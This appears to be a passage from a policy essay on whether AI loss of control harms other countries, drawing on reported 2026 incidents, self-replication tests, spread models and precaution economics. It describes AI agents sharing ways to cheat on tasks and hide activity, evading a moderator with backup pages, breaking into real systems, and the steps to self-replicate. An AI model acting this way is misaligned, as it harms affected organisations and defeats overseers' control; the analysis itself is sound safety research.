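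A less damaging episode that spring is a clearer case. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board, where they shared ways of cheating on tasks and of hiding what they were doing. The software developer Simon Willison dates their first posts to 24 May. A human moderator began cleaning up on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backups with names at the end of the alphabet. Apart from one last burst in early July, their activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down.

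Agents from an American company interfered with a website in another country and made work for the person who maintained it. But according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI called the episode a case of misalignment but disputed one expert's description of it as attempted hacking.

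After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, whose countries it does not name. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

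In one of these runs, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, believing the registry was part of the exercise. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that Claude did not know existed, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anyone in the world can download from such a registry, so only chance determined which countries the package reached.

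Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models were doing what the test asked. That is a fair description of the models that believed they were in a simulation. It fits the older Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. The distinction makes little difference to the people whose systems Claude entered, but it affects the remedy, because better alignment methods would not have closed the connection to the internet.

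There may be more such cases. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds are a handful of posts, many are unconfirmed, and most have no known link to any company.

Foreign governments became involved even though the damage was small. Foo reported on 31 July that the European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), and OpenAI later sent the Commission a report on the wiki. But the Commission has limited power over such cases. As TNW notes, a company's duty to report serious incidents begins when it puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

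Harm from uncontrolled AI has crossed a national border, but it was slight. The agents needed somewhere to leave messages, and an American website would have served as well as the German one they used. If agents with similar skills got into the systems of hospitals or ports, they could cause a bounded loss of control in a country that had no part in building the agents. This is an inference. Vital services may be better isolated than a public wiki, and the 2026 agents had no reason to shut anything down.

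### Copies beyond the developer's reach

As far as OpenAI's summary and Anthropic's account show, the models in these incidents stayed on computers that their developers controlled or had chosen. The agents sent commands to other people's machines from there, so ending the test stopped the commands. A copy running abroad would be harder to deal with because its developer could not switch it off.

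To make such a copy, a system would have to obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and find machines powerful enough to run them. If the weights filled one terabyte, they would be about 1,400 times the size of a 731-megabyte private file that the agents took from Hugging Face, but a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection could move them in a little over two hours. Size alone would not prevent the theft if nobody was watching for large transfers. Finding the machines would be harder, because a large model needs expensive chips whose owners would probably notice if something else was using them.

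In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on 20 groups of tasks covering the skills a model would need to replicate itself. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only nine groups. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

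Those models are now far out of date, so the results are better evidence of which steps are difficult than of what current models can do. The incidents of 2026 provide more recent, though unplanned, evidence about the same steps.

| What self-replication requires | Tests in 2025 | Incidents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money, accounts and computing power | Models could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks | Claude failed to raise money for a phone number, then opened accounts without one; OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials |
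| The model's own weights | Models could take them if security was simple | Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out; OpenAI's summary reports no theft of weights |
| A working copy on another machine | Models could write programs that spread themselves | Agents ran small control programs on dozens of servers, but not copies of themselves |
| Staying there for a long time | Models struggled to set up lasting copies | Agents kept access for days, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind |

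Agents have shown several of the separate skills outside tests, including some that models struggled with in 2025, but no agent in these incidents combined them. The agents weren't trying to copy themselves, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that they couldn't have. Both the tests and the incidents are consistent with Casper and Mindermann's judgement that a full loss of control was not yet possible.

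### Would anyone catch it and stop it?

People who expect such a spread to fail can point to how these incidents ended. Hugging Face detected the intruder and removed it. The registry's security systems took down Claude's package after about an hour. OpenAI found that its latest monitoring software, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring, better controls and further work on alignment can overcome this kind of risk. A copy of a large model would also be easier to find than a message on a wiki, because it would need scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

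The record of detection before July is less reassuring. An agent left the first message for other agents in OpenAI's systems on 12 May, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. On 27 June an alert led staff to the message board, but they were advised that they need not stop the test. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic did not find the earliest of its incidents, which dates from April, until July. The affected organisations had not noticed anything. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or a regulator, revealed the wiki episode.

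OpenAI had improved its monitoring software using what it learned from the incident, so its result is better evidence that the software would catch a repeat than that it would catch something new. Agents may also try to hide what they are doing. METR found that agents had disguised their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the records its monitors read.

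Even a developer that knows about a problem may take time to find every running copy. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but it then found another version still in use on 29 July. These models were running on OpenAI's own machines. To shut down copies on foreign computers, it would have to ask the computers' owners or another government for help.

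Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights that it could run on its own machines. Using this model, it completed the analysis in hours instead of days.

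Whether copies would spread depends on how many new ones each copy starts before somebody removes it. If the average is below one, the copies die out. At an average of 0.5, one escaped copy leads to two copies in total, counting itself, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. Above one, the number tends to keep growing until the copies run out of suitable machines. Even a quite imperfect defence can therefore contain the spread, which supports the optimists. But if removal slows slightly, the average can rise above one.

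Copies of a misaligned system could keep spreading if enough of them reached countries that were slow to remove them. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days. Countries with good detection remove a copy after five days, so a copy there produces 0.5 new ones on average. Slow countries take 20 days, so a copy there produces two. If one copy in ten lands in a slow country, the overall average is 0.65 and the copies die out. If half do, the average is 1.25 and they spread. If more than half did, they would spread even if every other country removed its copies immediately. A capable system might also look for places where nobody was removing copies, and then faster removal elsewhere would not be enough.

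No one has measured these rates for AI systems, and a shortage of chips could keep the average well below one for years. But each country would then depend on the others' ability to detect and remove copies, which is another form of the weaker-link problem. The country that let the spread continue might not be the builder state, or have any AI developers.

### Customers, trading partners and armies

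A misaligned system can cause harm abroad without breaking into anything if foreign customers have already given it access. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the Hugging Face attack, is a released product available in Europe. A hidden fault in such a model could affect firms and ministries in dozens of countries at the same time. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend examining how one failure could cascade through connected systems before anyone uses AI in areas such as infrastructure and defence.

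For this to happen, the fault has to appear in the version that customers use. After the incident, OpenAI found in tests that the instructions and software of its public products could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. Customers may run far more than 100 times as many tasks as the company does in its tests, which could offset that reduction. But few customers ask a model to complete an impossible hacking task and let it keep trying for days.

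Dependence also makes a system harder to stop. OpenAI could shut down its internal research model without interrupting any customer's work. If hospitals and government offices abroad had relied on it, shutting it down would have harmed them, and the company might have waited longer to be sure it was necessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence, distributed systems and the difficulty of detecting a problem among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model, since people around the world may already be running their own copies.

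Economic damage can reach other countries even if the AI system does not. If a failure cut the builder state's imports by 10% for a year, a neighbour whose exports to that state were worth 20% of its own economy would directly lose about 2% of its output, while a distant country whose exports there were worth 1% would lose about 0.1%. Banks that had lent to the builder state could spread the losses further. This route is the easiest to believe because it requires only that the AI system can do serious damage at home. But it passes on only part of the damage, and much less of it to countries with weak economic links to the builder state.

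Military escalation would concentrate the harm instead. An AI system that helps interpret radar or intelligence reports could mistakenly indicate that an attack was under way and lead its own government to strike another state. This would require officials to trust the system and act before checking its conclusion. The system could be behaving exactly as it did in testing, so the cause could be an ordinary malfunction as well as misalignment.

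A government might also mistake an uncontrolled system for a foreign attack. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it knew that AI agents had broken in but not which model they ran on or who was behind them. The source was not identified as an American company's test until 20 July. Hugging Face could wait for an answer, but if agents from one nuclear-armed state had entered another's military network, commanders might have felt they had to respond before they knew whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. The other government could truthfully deny ordering it, but the commanders could not tell from the denial alone whether it was true.

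Nothing like this is publicly known to have happened, and the Hugging Face comparison shows only that attribution can take days. A war of this kind would usually be a bounded loss of control, but people elsewhere would still have a strong interest in preventing it if the two states had large nuclear arsenals.

### When no country is spared

A strict loss of control affects all of humanity by definition, so it satisfies the first premise without having to spread from one country to the next. But the claim that a loss of control could become strict needs support. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing how AI could cause severe disruption isn't enough. People live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, and some might survive and adapt after a disaster that destroyed most of what the rest depended on.

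In one proposed path to extinction, an AI system's activity has serious effects in the real world, those effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe, and people are then unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The incidents of 2026 support the claim that agents can have unintended effects in the real world, on a small scale. They offer a little evidence about how attempts to intervene can be delayed, and none about the collapse of civilisation or the failure to recover from it.

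The probability of completing all five steps depends on how closely they are linked. If each step had an even chance, regardless of the others, the whole path would be completed about 3% of the time. But success at one step could make the next more likely. For example, a system capable enough to defeat every attempt to stop it might also be able to prevent recovery. If the first step had an even chance, and each later one were 90% likely once the earlier steps had happened, the probability would be about 33%. These figures are only illustrations, and Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no probability of their own. People who disagree about extinction often disagree about whether a system that could cause a global disaster could also make humanity extinct.

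Permanent disempowerment could happen more slowly and without any disaster. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people could no longer realistically take back control of those decisions. Stix and colleagues left this possibility out of their scenarios because it is so uncertain, but it belongs with strict loss of control because it would be permanent and affect all of humanity.

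A country could keep its courts, ministries and army in human hands and still be affected. If AI systems ran the larger economies and armed forces around it, its people would control their own institutions but have little influence over the world beyond them. Some places might be spared for a long time, though not necessarily the country that built the systems. How much control a country lost would depend on how much authority it and its neighbours had given to AI, and they could take that authority back as long as people were still able to replace the systems. The loss would cross borders gradually, which would make it harder to notice than a broken server.

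## When would the damage fall mainly on the state that built the system?

Damage from a loss of control may cross borders and still fall mainly on the state that built the system. If an American AI system caused $100 billion of damage and $1 billion of it reached Canada, Canadians would have had little reason to spend much on preventing the failure. This case would satisfy the argument's first premise, that loss of control anywhere harms others, but the harm to others would be too small to make helping a rival worthwhile. The argument holds only if outsiders bear a large amount of the damage, and there are good reasons to doubt that they always would.

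### Why the builder state might suffer most

A misaligned system starts out on its developer's computers and already has some access to them. It works with the developer's staff every day and may write much of the developer's code. To do damage abroad, it usually has to break in somewhere or persuade somebody to let it in. Even in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, other agents took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers.

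The developer's government and armed forces are also likely to be among its first customers. Ministries tend to prefer domestic suppliers for sensitive work, and few armed forces would let a rival state's AI system plan their operations. If the developer's system sabotaged military supplies or helped a small group seize power, most of the victims would live in the state that built it.

Many failures would also stop well short of a global disaster. Blomquist and colleagues expect many safety problems to appear first locally or regionally, for example in the reliability of infrastructure. They note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began as local or national concerns. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to reforms within the United States, which had the strongest reason to fix its own reactors, before it contributed to international standards.

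Other countries can also protect themselves by blocking traffic from the builder state's networks, suspending its companies' accounts and switching off imported systems. These steps would be expensive, but the builder state can't protect itself this way because it cannot cut itself off from its own hospitals and power grid.

A rival state may even gain from a failure. Suppose a failure costs the state that built the system $100 billion and forces its leading developer to stop work for a year. The rival loses $10 billion in trade, but its own AI companies win customers worth $15 billion. The rival is $5 billion better off, so if it counts only money, paying to prevent the failure would be against its interest.

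These arguments are most convincing for a failure that people notice early, inside a laboratory or a ministry. They are much less so for a product with customers in a hundred countries, because that system already has access to computers abroad. Blocking foreign networks works only if officials act before the system gets in and their own country can manage without it. A rival can profit from the builder state's setback only if the world economy still works after the disaster.

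### Dividing up the benefit of a precaution

Suppose a disaster would cause total damage D, with a share s falling on the state that built the system, and a precaution lowers the chance of the disaster by d. On average, the precaution is worth s × D × d to that state and (1 − s) × D × d to everyone else.

Suppose the damage would be $100 billion and the precaution lowers its chance by ten percentage points, so D = 100 and d = 0.1. The precaution is then worth $10 billion in total, whatever share of the damage would fall on the state that built the system.

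| Share of the damage at home | Worth to the builder state | Worth to everyone else | Worthwhile precautions the builder state won't fund alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (s = 0.9) | $9 billion | $1 billion | Those costing $9 billion to $10 billion |
| 20% (s = 0.2) | $2 billion | $8 billion | Those costing $2 billion to $10 billion |

Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and would prevent $10 billion in damage worldwide. A builder state that would suffer 90% of that damage should pay for the precaution without any encouragement, and outsiders who offered to help would mostly be replacing money it already had reason to spend. A builder state that would suffer only 20% of the damage would save just $2 billion, so it should refuse to pay the full cost itself. It would need at least $3 billion from outsiders, who would still come out up to $5 billion ahead.

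When more of the damage falls on the state that built the system, that state has more reason to be careful, and other states, including its rivals, have less reason to help it. This is still reassuring, because the government best placed to control the developer is also the one with the most to lose.

When most of the damage would fall on the builder state, outsiders have a reason to ignore small disasters but not very large ones, because their losses depend on the size of the disaster as well as on their share of it. If a $10,000 billion disaster fell 90% on the builder state, outsiders would still lose $1,000 billion, more than twelve times the $80 billion they would lose from a $100 billion disaster that fell 80% on them.

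The builder state and the company that developed the system also bear different losses. If $90 billion of the damage fell on the state, but only $5 billion of that on the company, the precaution would be worth $9 billion to the state and $0.5 billion to the company. The company would not pay the precaution's $5 billion cost unless the government required it to. Domestic damage therefore gives a government a strong reason to regulate, but does not by itself make a company careful.

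Even when outsiders bear most of the damage, they may not act. If 50 countries each bore an equal part of the $80 billion, the precaution would be worth $160 million to each of them, and none would pay the missing $3 billion alone. If one large country bore half of the damage, the precaution would be worth $4 billion to it, and it would have reason to pay the full $3 billion. Damage abroad therefore does more to encourage cooperation when it is concentrated in a few countries.

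### Why extinction has no shares

In an extinction, every state loses everything it has, so this arithmetic doesn't apply. It works only if the total damage is fixed, so that a larger share for one country means a smaller share for the others.

Suppose the builder state values its own survival at $50 trillion, and two other states value theirs at $50 trillion and $100 trillion. The builder state's share of the total loss is 25%. If a fourth state that valued its survival at $200 trillion were added, that share would fall to 12.5%, but the builder state would still lose $50 trillion. In both cases, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $500 billion to the builder state. If the disaster instead caused a fixed total loss, halving the builder state's share would halve what it gained from cutting the risk.

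When the disaster is extinction, a small share of the damage therefore doesn't imply a weak motive to prevent it. Outsiders also can't treat it as mainly the builder state's problem, since they would die too. The builder state still has less reason to act than would be best for the world, because it counts only its own $50 trillion loss. But its motive does not shrink as the number of other victims grows.

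*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives a further reason for treating extinction separately. Destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because survivors of partial destruction can rebuild, whereas total destruction also takes away the future. The paper then treats the harm as effectively infinite, which would make it impossible to weigh against any benefit. This is hard to apply to policy, because any precaution that lowered the risk at all would be justified whatever the sacrifice, and a government would have no way to choose between a good precaution and a poor one. Economists who study the question usually give survival a very large but finite value.

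### Is a large state's own stake enough?

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a public good that it would provide the good alone. A shipping company that owns most of the boats in a harbour, for example, might pay for a lighthouse even if the other owners contributed nothing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act this way on AI safety, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect everyone else. They warn that great powers acting separately could also provoke one another to race, which would undo some of the benefit.

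Whether one state's stake is large enough is partly a question of numbers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimated what the United States should be willing to pay to prevent a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. They considered a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and expected it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Their estimate of the benefit has four steps:

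1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. Among 330 million Americans, the package would save at least 181,500 lives on average.
3. American regulators put a value on small reductions in people's risk of death. At the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million for each life saved, the package is worth $1.27 trillion.
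4. The benefit comes at the end of the decade, and discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package would therefore be worth its cost to Americans even if they gave no weight to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

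The estimate assumes that everyone in the world is equally likely to die, so Americans would make up only about 4% of the deaths. Even so, the risk to Americans alone is enough to justify the spending. A government can therefore have a good reason to prevent damage that would fall mainly on other countries, provided the damage would be large enough.

The weakest part of the estimate is its first step, the figure of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement. At the conservative figures, the benefit is also only 1.6 times the cost, which leaves little margin if a government programme costs more or achieves less than planned.

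The package as a whole is also a poor guide to AI in particular, because most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics. Up to $10 billion would go to AI research on alignment, understanding what models have learned, and governance. At the same conservative values, that money would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. People who think AI poses a serious danger should find this a low bar, though nobody knows how much risk $10 billion of research would remove.

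Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, looked at AI alone. In the March 2025 version of his paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a simple calculation. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. Jones then adds a model in which spending removes risk at a diminishing rate. The main case makes the following assumptions:

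- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, or about $13,400 a year for each American. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were half as large, the best level of spending would still be 8.3% of output.

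Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national output and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the danger was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For instance, if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, with all else equal, spending would not be worthwhile. A government that doubts the danger can use the same model to justify spending nothing.

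Both estimates assume that a state can reduce the total risk by spending money. This is a reasonable simplification for a country that builds most of the dangerous systems, but it leaves out the risk from foreign developers. If the American government can influence only its own companies, its spending can't remove that foreign risk. If only 20% of the risk were removable, instead of half, the best level of spending in Jones's model would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%. A country would still have reason to spend heavily on care at home, but carelessness abroad would make that spending less effective.

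Olson's idea also works less well for weakest-link goods. The owner of the largest fleet can build the lighthouse alone, but on Hirshleifer's island even the richest landowner would have to pay for the neighbours' dikes as well as their own.

Some precautions would also cost more than any single state should pay. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They conservatively estimate that it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the United States should not buy it alone. If other countries value the protection in proportion to their incomes, and the United States has about a quarter of the world's income, the measure is worth about $2.6 trillion to the world. Other countries would need to contribute only $354 billion to make the measure worthwhile for everyone.

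A state's own stake can even encourage it to take risks. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. If people keep valuing extra income highly as they get richer, the answer can be as high as 33%. If its value to them falls off faster, they should accept 2% or less. But even this second group should accept a risk of about 25% if AI would also halve the death rate by curing diseases, because they care about their total risk of dying. These figures count only the interests of people alive today. A government that reasoned this way could knowingly accept a large risk for its own citizens and impose the same risk on people in other countries, who had no say.

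Fear of extinction may not increase spending on prevention either. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a model in which a higher risk of extinction makes a society more impatient, because the future it would be saving for may never come. The society then becomes less willing to make long-term investments, including in preventing extinction. The effect depends on how soon the precautions would reduce the risk. An alignment method that lowers the danger next year should lose little of its appeal, but a thirty-year research programme could lose a lot.

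### What Chernobyl shows about damage at home

Past accidents give some idea of how damage divides between the country responsible and everyone else. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, and wind carried radioactive material across Europe. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later estimated the average dose, in millisieverts, that different groups had received by 2005. An average person receives about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. Multiplying each group's average dose by its size gives its total dose.

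| Group | People | Average dose (millisieverts) | Total dose (person-sieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who cleaned up the site | 530,000 | 120 | 64,000 |
| People evacuated in 1986 | 115,000 | 30 | 3,500 |
| Other residents of Ukraine, Belarus and the affected parts of Russia | 98 million | 1.3 | 127,000 |
| Residents of other European countries | 500 million | 0.3 | 150,000 |

By this measure, about 56% of the damage fell within the Soviet Union and 44% outside it. But the dose abroad was spread across so many people that the average person there received about an eighth of a year's natural background radiation. The observable harm was far more concentrated. Acute radiation sickness killed 28 people within months, all of whom had been working at the site. By 2005, doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children in the three Soviet republics,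 and radioactive iodine in milk probably caused a large share of them.

The economic and political effects were also heaviest in the Soviet Union. Belarus, which did not operate the plant but received much of the fallout, estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, later wrote that Chernobyl may have been the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. No foreign government fell because of the accident, but Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy closed its reactors. British officials restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012.

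A government that expected an AI disaster to resemble Chernobyl would conclude that a rival's carelessness mainly endangered the rival. But the prospect of bearing a large share of the damage had not made the Soviet Union careful. Soviet engineers discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods into a reactor of this type could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it, but the authorities did not correct the flaw. They announced the accident only after a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Having the most to lose gave Soviet officials a reason to act, but they could not respond to problems that they hid from one another.

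Harm from an AI system would spread differently from Chernobyl's fallout. Radioactive material becomes more dilute as it travels and decays with time, so distance protected most of Europe. Distance would give little protection against an AI system that moved through the internet, because a copy would be as capable in Brazil as in the country that built the system, and it could make further copies there.

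### NotPetya and damage that lands elsewhere

The malicious software NotPetya spread in a way that resembles this more closely. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to a program that Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. It then copied itself between computers on company networks and made their files unusable. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

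Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, about three quarters of them in the first days, according to an estimate by the security company ESET. But multinational companies had offices in Ukraine, and their internal networks carried the software around the world. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. The American firms Merck and FedEx, France's Saint-Gobain and Denmark's Maersk together lost about $2 billion. Maersk, one of the world's largest shipping companies, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

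Russia, which built the software, seems to have suffered very little of this damage, although some Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, reported attacks. If the attribution is right, Russia's share of the damage was close to zero, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about access. The damage also reached many people whom the attackers probably had no interest in harming, because software that spreads automatically can travel beyond the target country. A company's exposure depended more on its network than on its nationality.

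NotPetya is a poor guide to how much of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on the state that built the system, because the attackers deliberately released it abroad. A misaligned system would normally start inside its developer's own network, as an escaped weapon would, and could do its first damage there. NotPetya is more useful for judging what happens after that, although it could not change its methods when defenders responded, and most of its spread was over within a day. A capable AI system might adapt, which would make it harder to contain, but it would also need much more powerful computers than NotPetya did.

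The two cases suggest that where the damage falls depends heavily on how it spreads. If an AI disaster caused physical destruction near the developer, most of the damage would probably fall on the developer's own country, as at Chernobyl. If it spread through the networks of multinational companies, other countries could suffer most of the damage. We can't learn much from either case about a strict loss of control, in which no country would be left to compare with another.

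### Whose problem do governments think it is?

States act on the damage they expect, so a government that believes a rival's AI system would harm only the rival will see no reason to help, even if that belief is wrong.

Chinese officials have said publicly that AI systems built elsewhere could harm China. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer systems behind China's vital services, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). His concern is not quite the same as loss of control, because a foreign government or criminal could deliberately use such a model against China.

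The minister's main worry in the essay is that people will use AI to damage social stability, for example through deepfakes and influence operations, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The essay does not mention extinction. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that its six principal risks include a threat to the security of China's political regime. China's rivals would hardly share in a loss of regime security, and some might welcome it.

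Other Chinese institutions describe a danger to everyone. In 2024, China's cyberspace regulator warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It strengthened the warning in 2025, and an expert commentary on its website referred to risks to human survival, as The Straits Times also reports. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may still take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down.

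Chinese scholars also differ. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in interview excerpts printed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that a system surpassing humans in every respect would be less controllable, and that safety should come first. The political economist Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, according to the introduction to a translation of his work in *China's AI Strategy*. The introduction contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence, a costly bet with unclear returns, with the Chinese leadership's emphasis on practical uses. If Chinese leaders see superintelligence mainly as an American gamble, they may expect the losses to fall mainly on America, although human extinction would harm China just as much.

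American leaders have talked more about losing to China than about a shared accident. In September 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins" and dismissed warnings of disaster as scenarios that would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported safety measures to keep AI from running out of control, but said losing America's lead would threaten national security. Both remarks appear in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, which takes them from Reuters and Axios. The newspaper's own position is that no winner can escape the risks. By November, after meeting President Xi, Trump was saying that the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails".

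Some commentators want to change what governments expect. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) contrasts a missile, which harms the country it is aimed at, with a pathogen, which can spread back to the country it came from. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) wants both American sceptics and China to become "properly scared". On the arithmetic above, fear would help most if governments feared an accident anywhere, because they would then have a reason to help prevent it. A government that feared only its rival's victory would race harder.

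Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what officials believe. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that defining the risk has become a form of international competition. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents American companies as essential partners in controlling them, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance and supports a larger role for other countries. Governments could believe what they say and still say it because it suits them, so what they are willing to pay for would be a better guide.

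A government that underestimates its share of the damage may reject safety measures that are worth more to it than they cost. Suppose an accident in China would cost the world $1,000 billion, and a quarter of that would fall on the United States. Lowering the chance of the accident by one percentage point would be worth $2.5 billion to Americans. An American official who expected only 2% of the damage to reach the United States would value the same reduction at $200 million, and would reject a programme that achieved it for $1 billion. An official who thought the United States would gain from China's setback would pay nothing for it.

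## Does the argument justify giving alignment methods to a rival?

Geoffrey Hinton expects countries to share methods for keeping AI under control. In an interview in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that countries cooperate when their interests align, and that none wants AI to take over. If any country found a good way to prevent that, he said, "they would be very happy to share it with other countries". *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that he wanted each country to do its own research and share the results with everyone.

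Hinton's prediction is about the giver, and it amounts to the argument's fourth premise, that the benefit of making a rival more careful outweighs what the giver loses by it. But a method protects nobody if the rival doesn't use it, so the prediction matters only if the third premise, that outsiders can make the rival more careful, also holds.

### When it pays to supply someone else's protection

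Economists have studied gifts of this sort since 1990, when Simon Vicary extended Hirshleifer's analysis of weakest-link goods to transfers between contributors. Vicary wrote that under certain circumstances such transfers "involve no altruism on the part of donors" (quoted in Lei, Tucker and Vesely, *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, 2007). For example, a landowner may pay for part of a neighbour's dike to protect their own house.

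Suppose two countries, North and South, both build advanced AI, and the lower of their levels of care determines how safe both are. Each level costs a country $10 billion. The table shows what each level is worth, in billions of dollars.

| Level of care | Worth to North | Worth to South | North's gain if it pays for both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 39 | 17 | 19 |
| 2nd | 35 | 14 | 15 |
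| 3rd | 31 | 11 | 11 |
| 4th | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| 5th | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| 6th | 19 | 2 | −1 |
| 7th | 15 | 0 | −5 |
| 8th | 11 | 0 | −9 |

South stops at three levels because the fourth is worth $8 billion to it and costs $10 billion. North would go up to eight if South matched it, but has no reason to go past three alone. Once South has paid for its three levels, North can gain $7 billion by paying for the fourth level in both countries, and another $3 billion by paying for the fifth. South gains $13 billion from the two extra levels without spending anything.

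North won't pay for the sixth level in both countries by itself, but both gain if South contributes between $1 billion and $2 billion. The seventh level costs $20 billion and is worth only $15 billion to the two combined. Even a generous North should therefore stop at six levels, two fewer than South would like.

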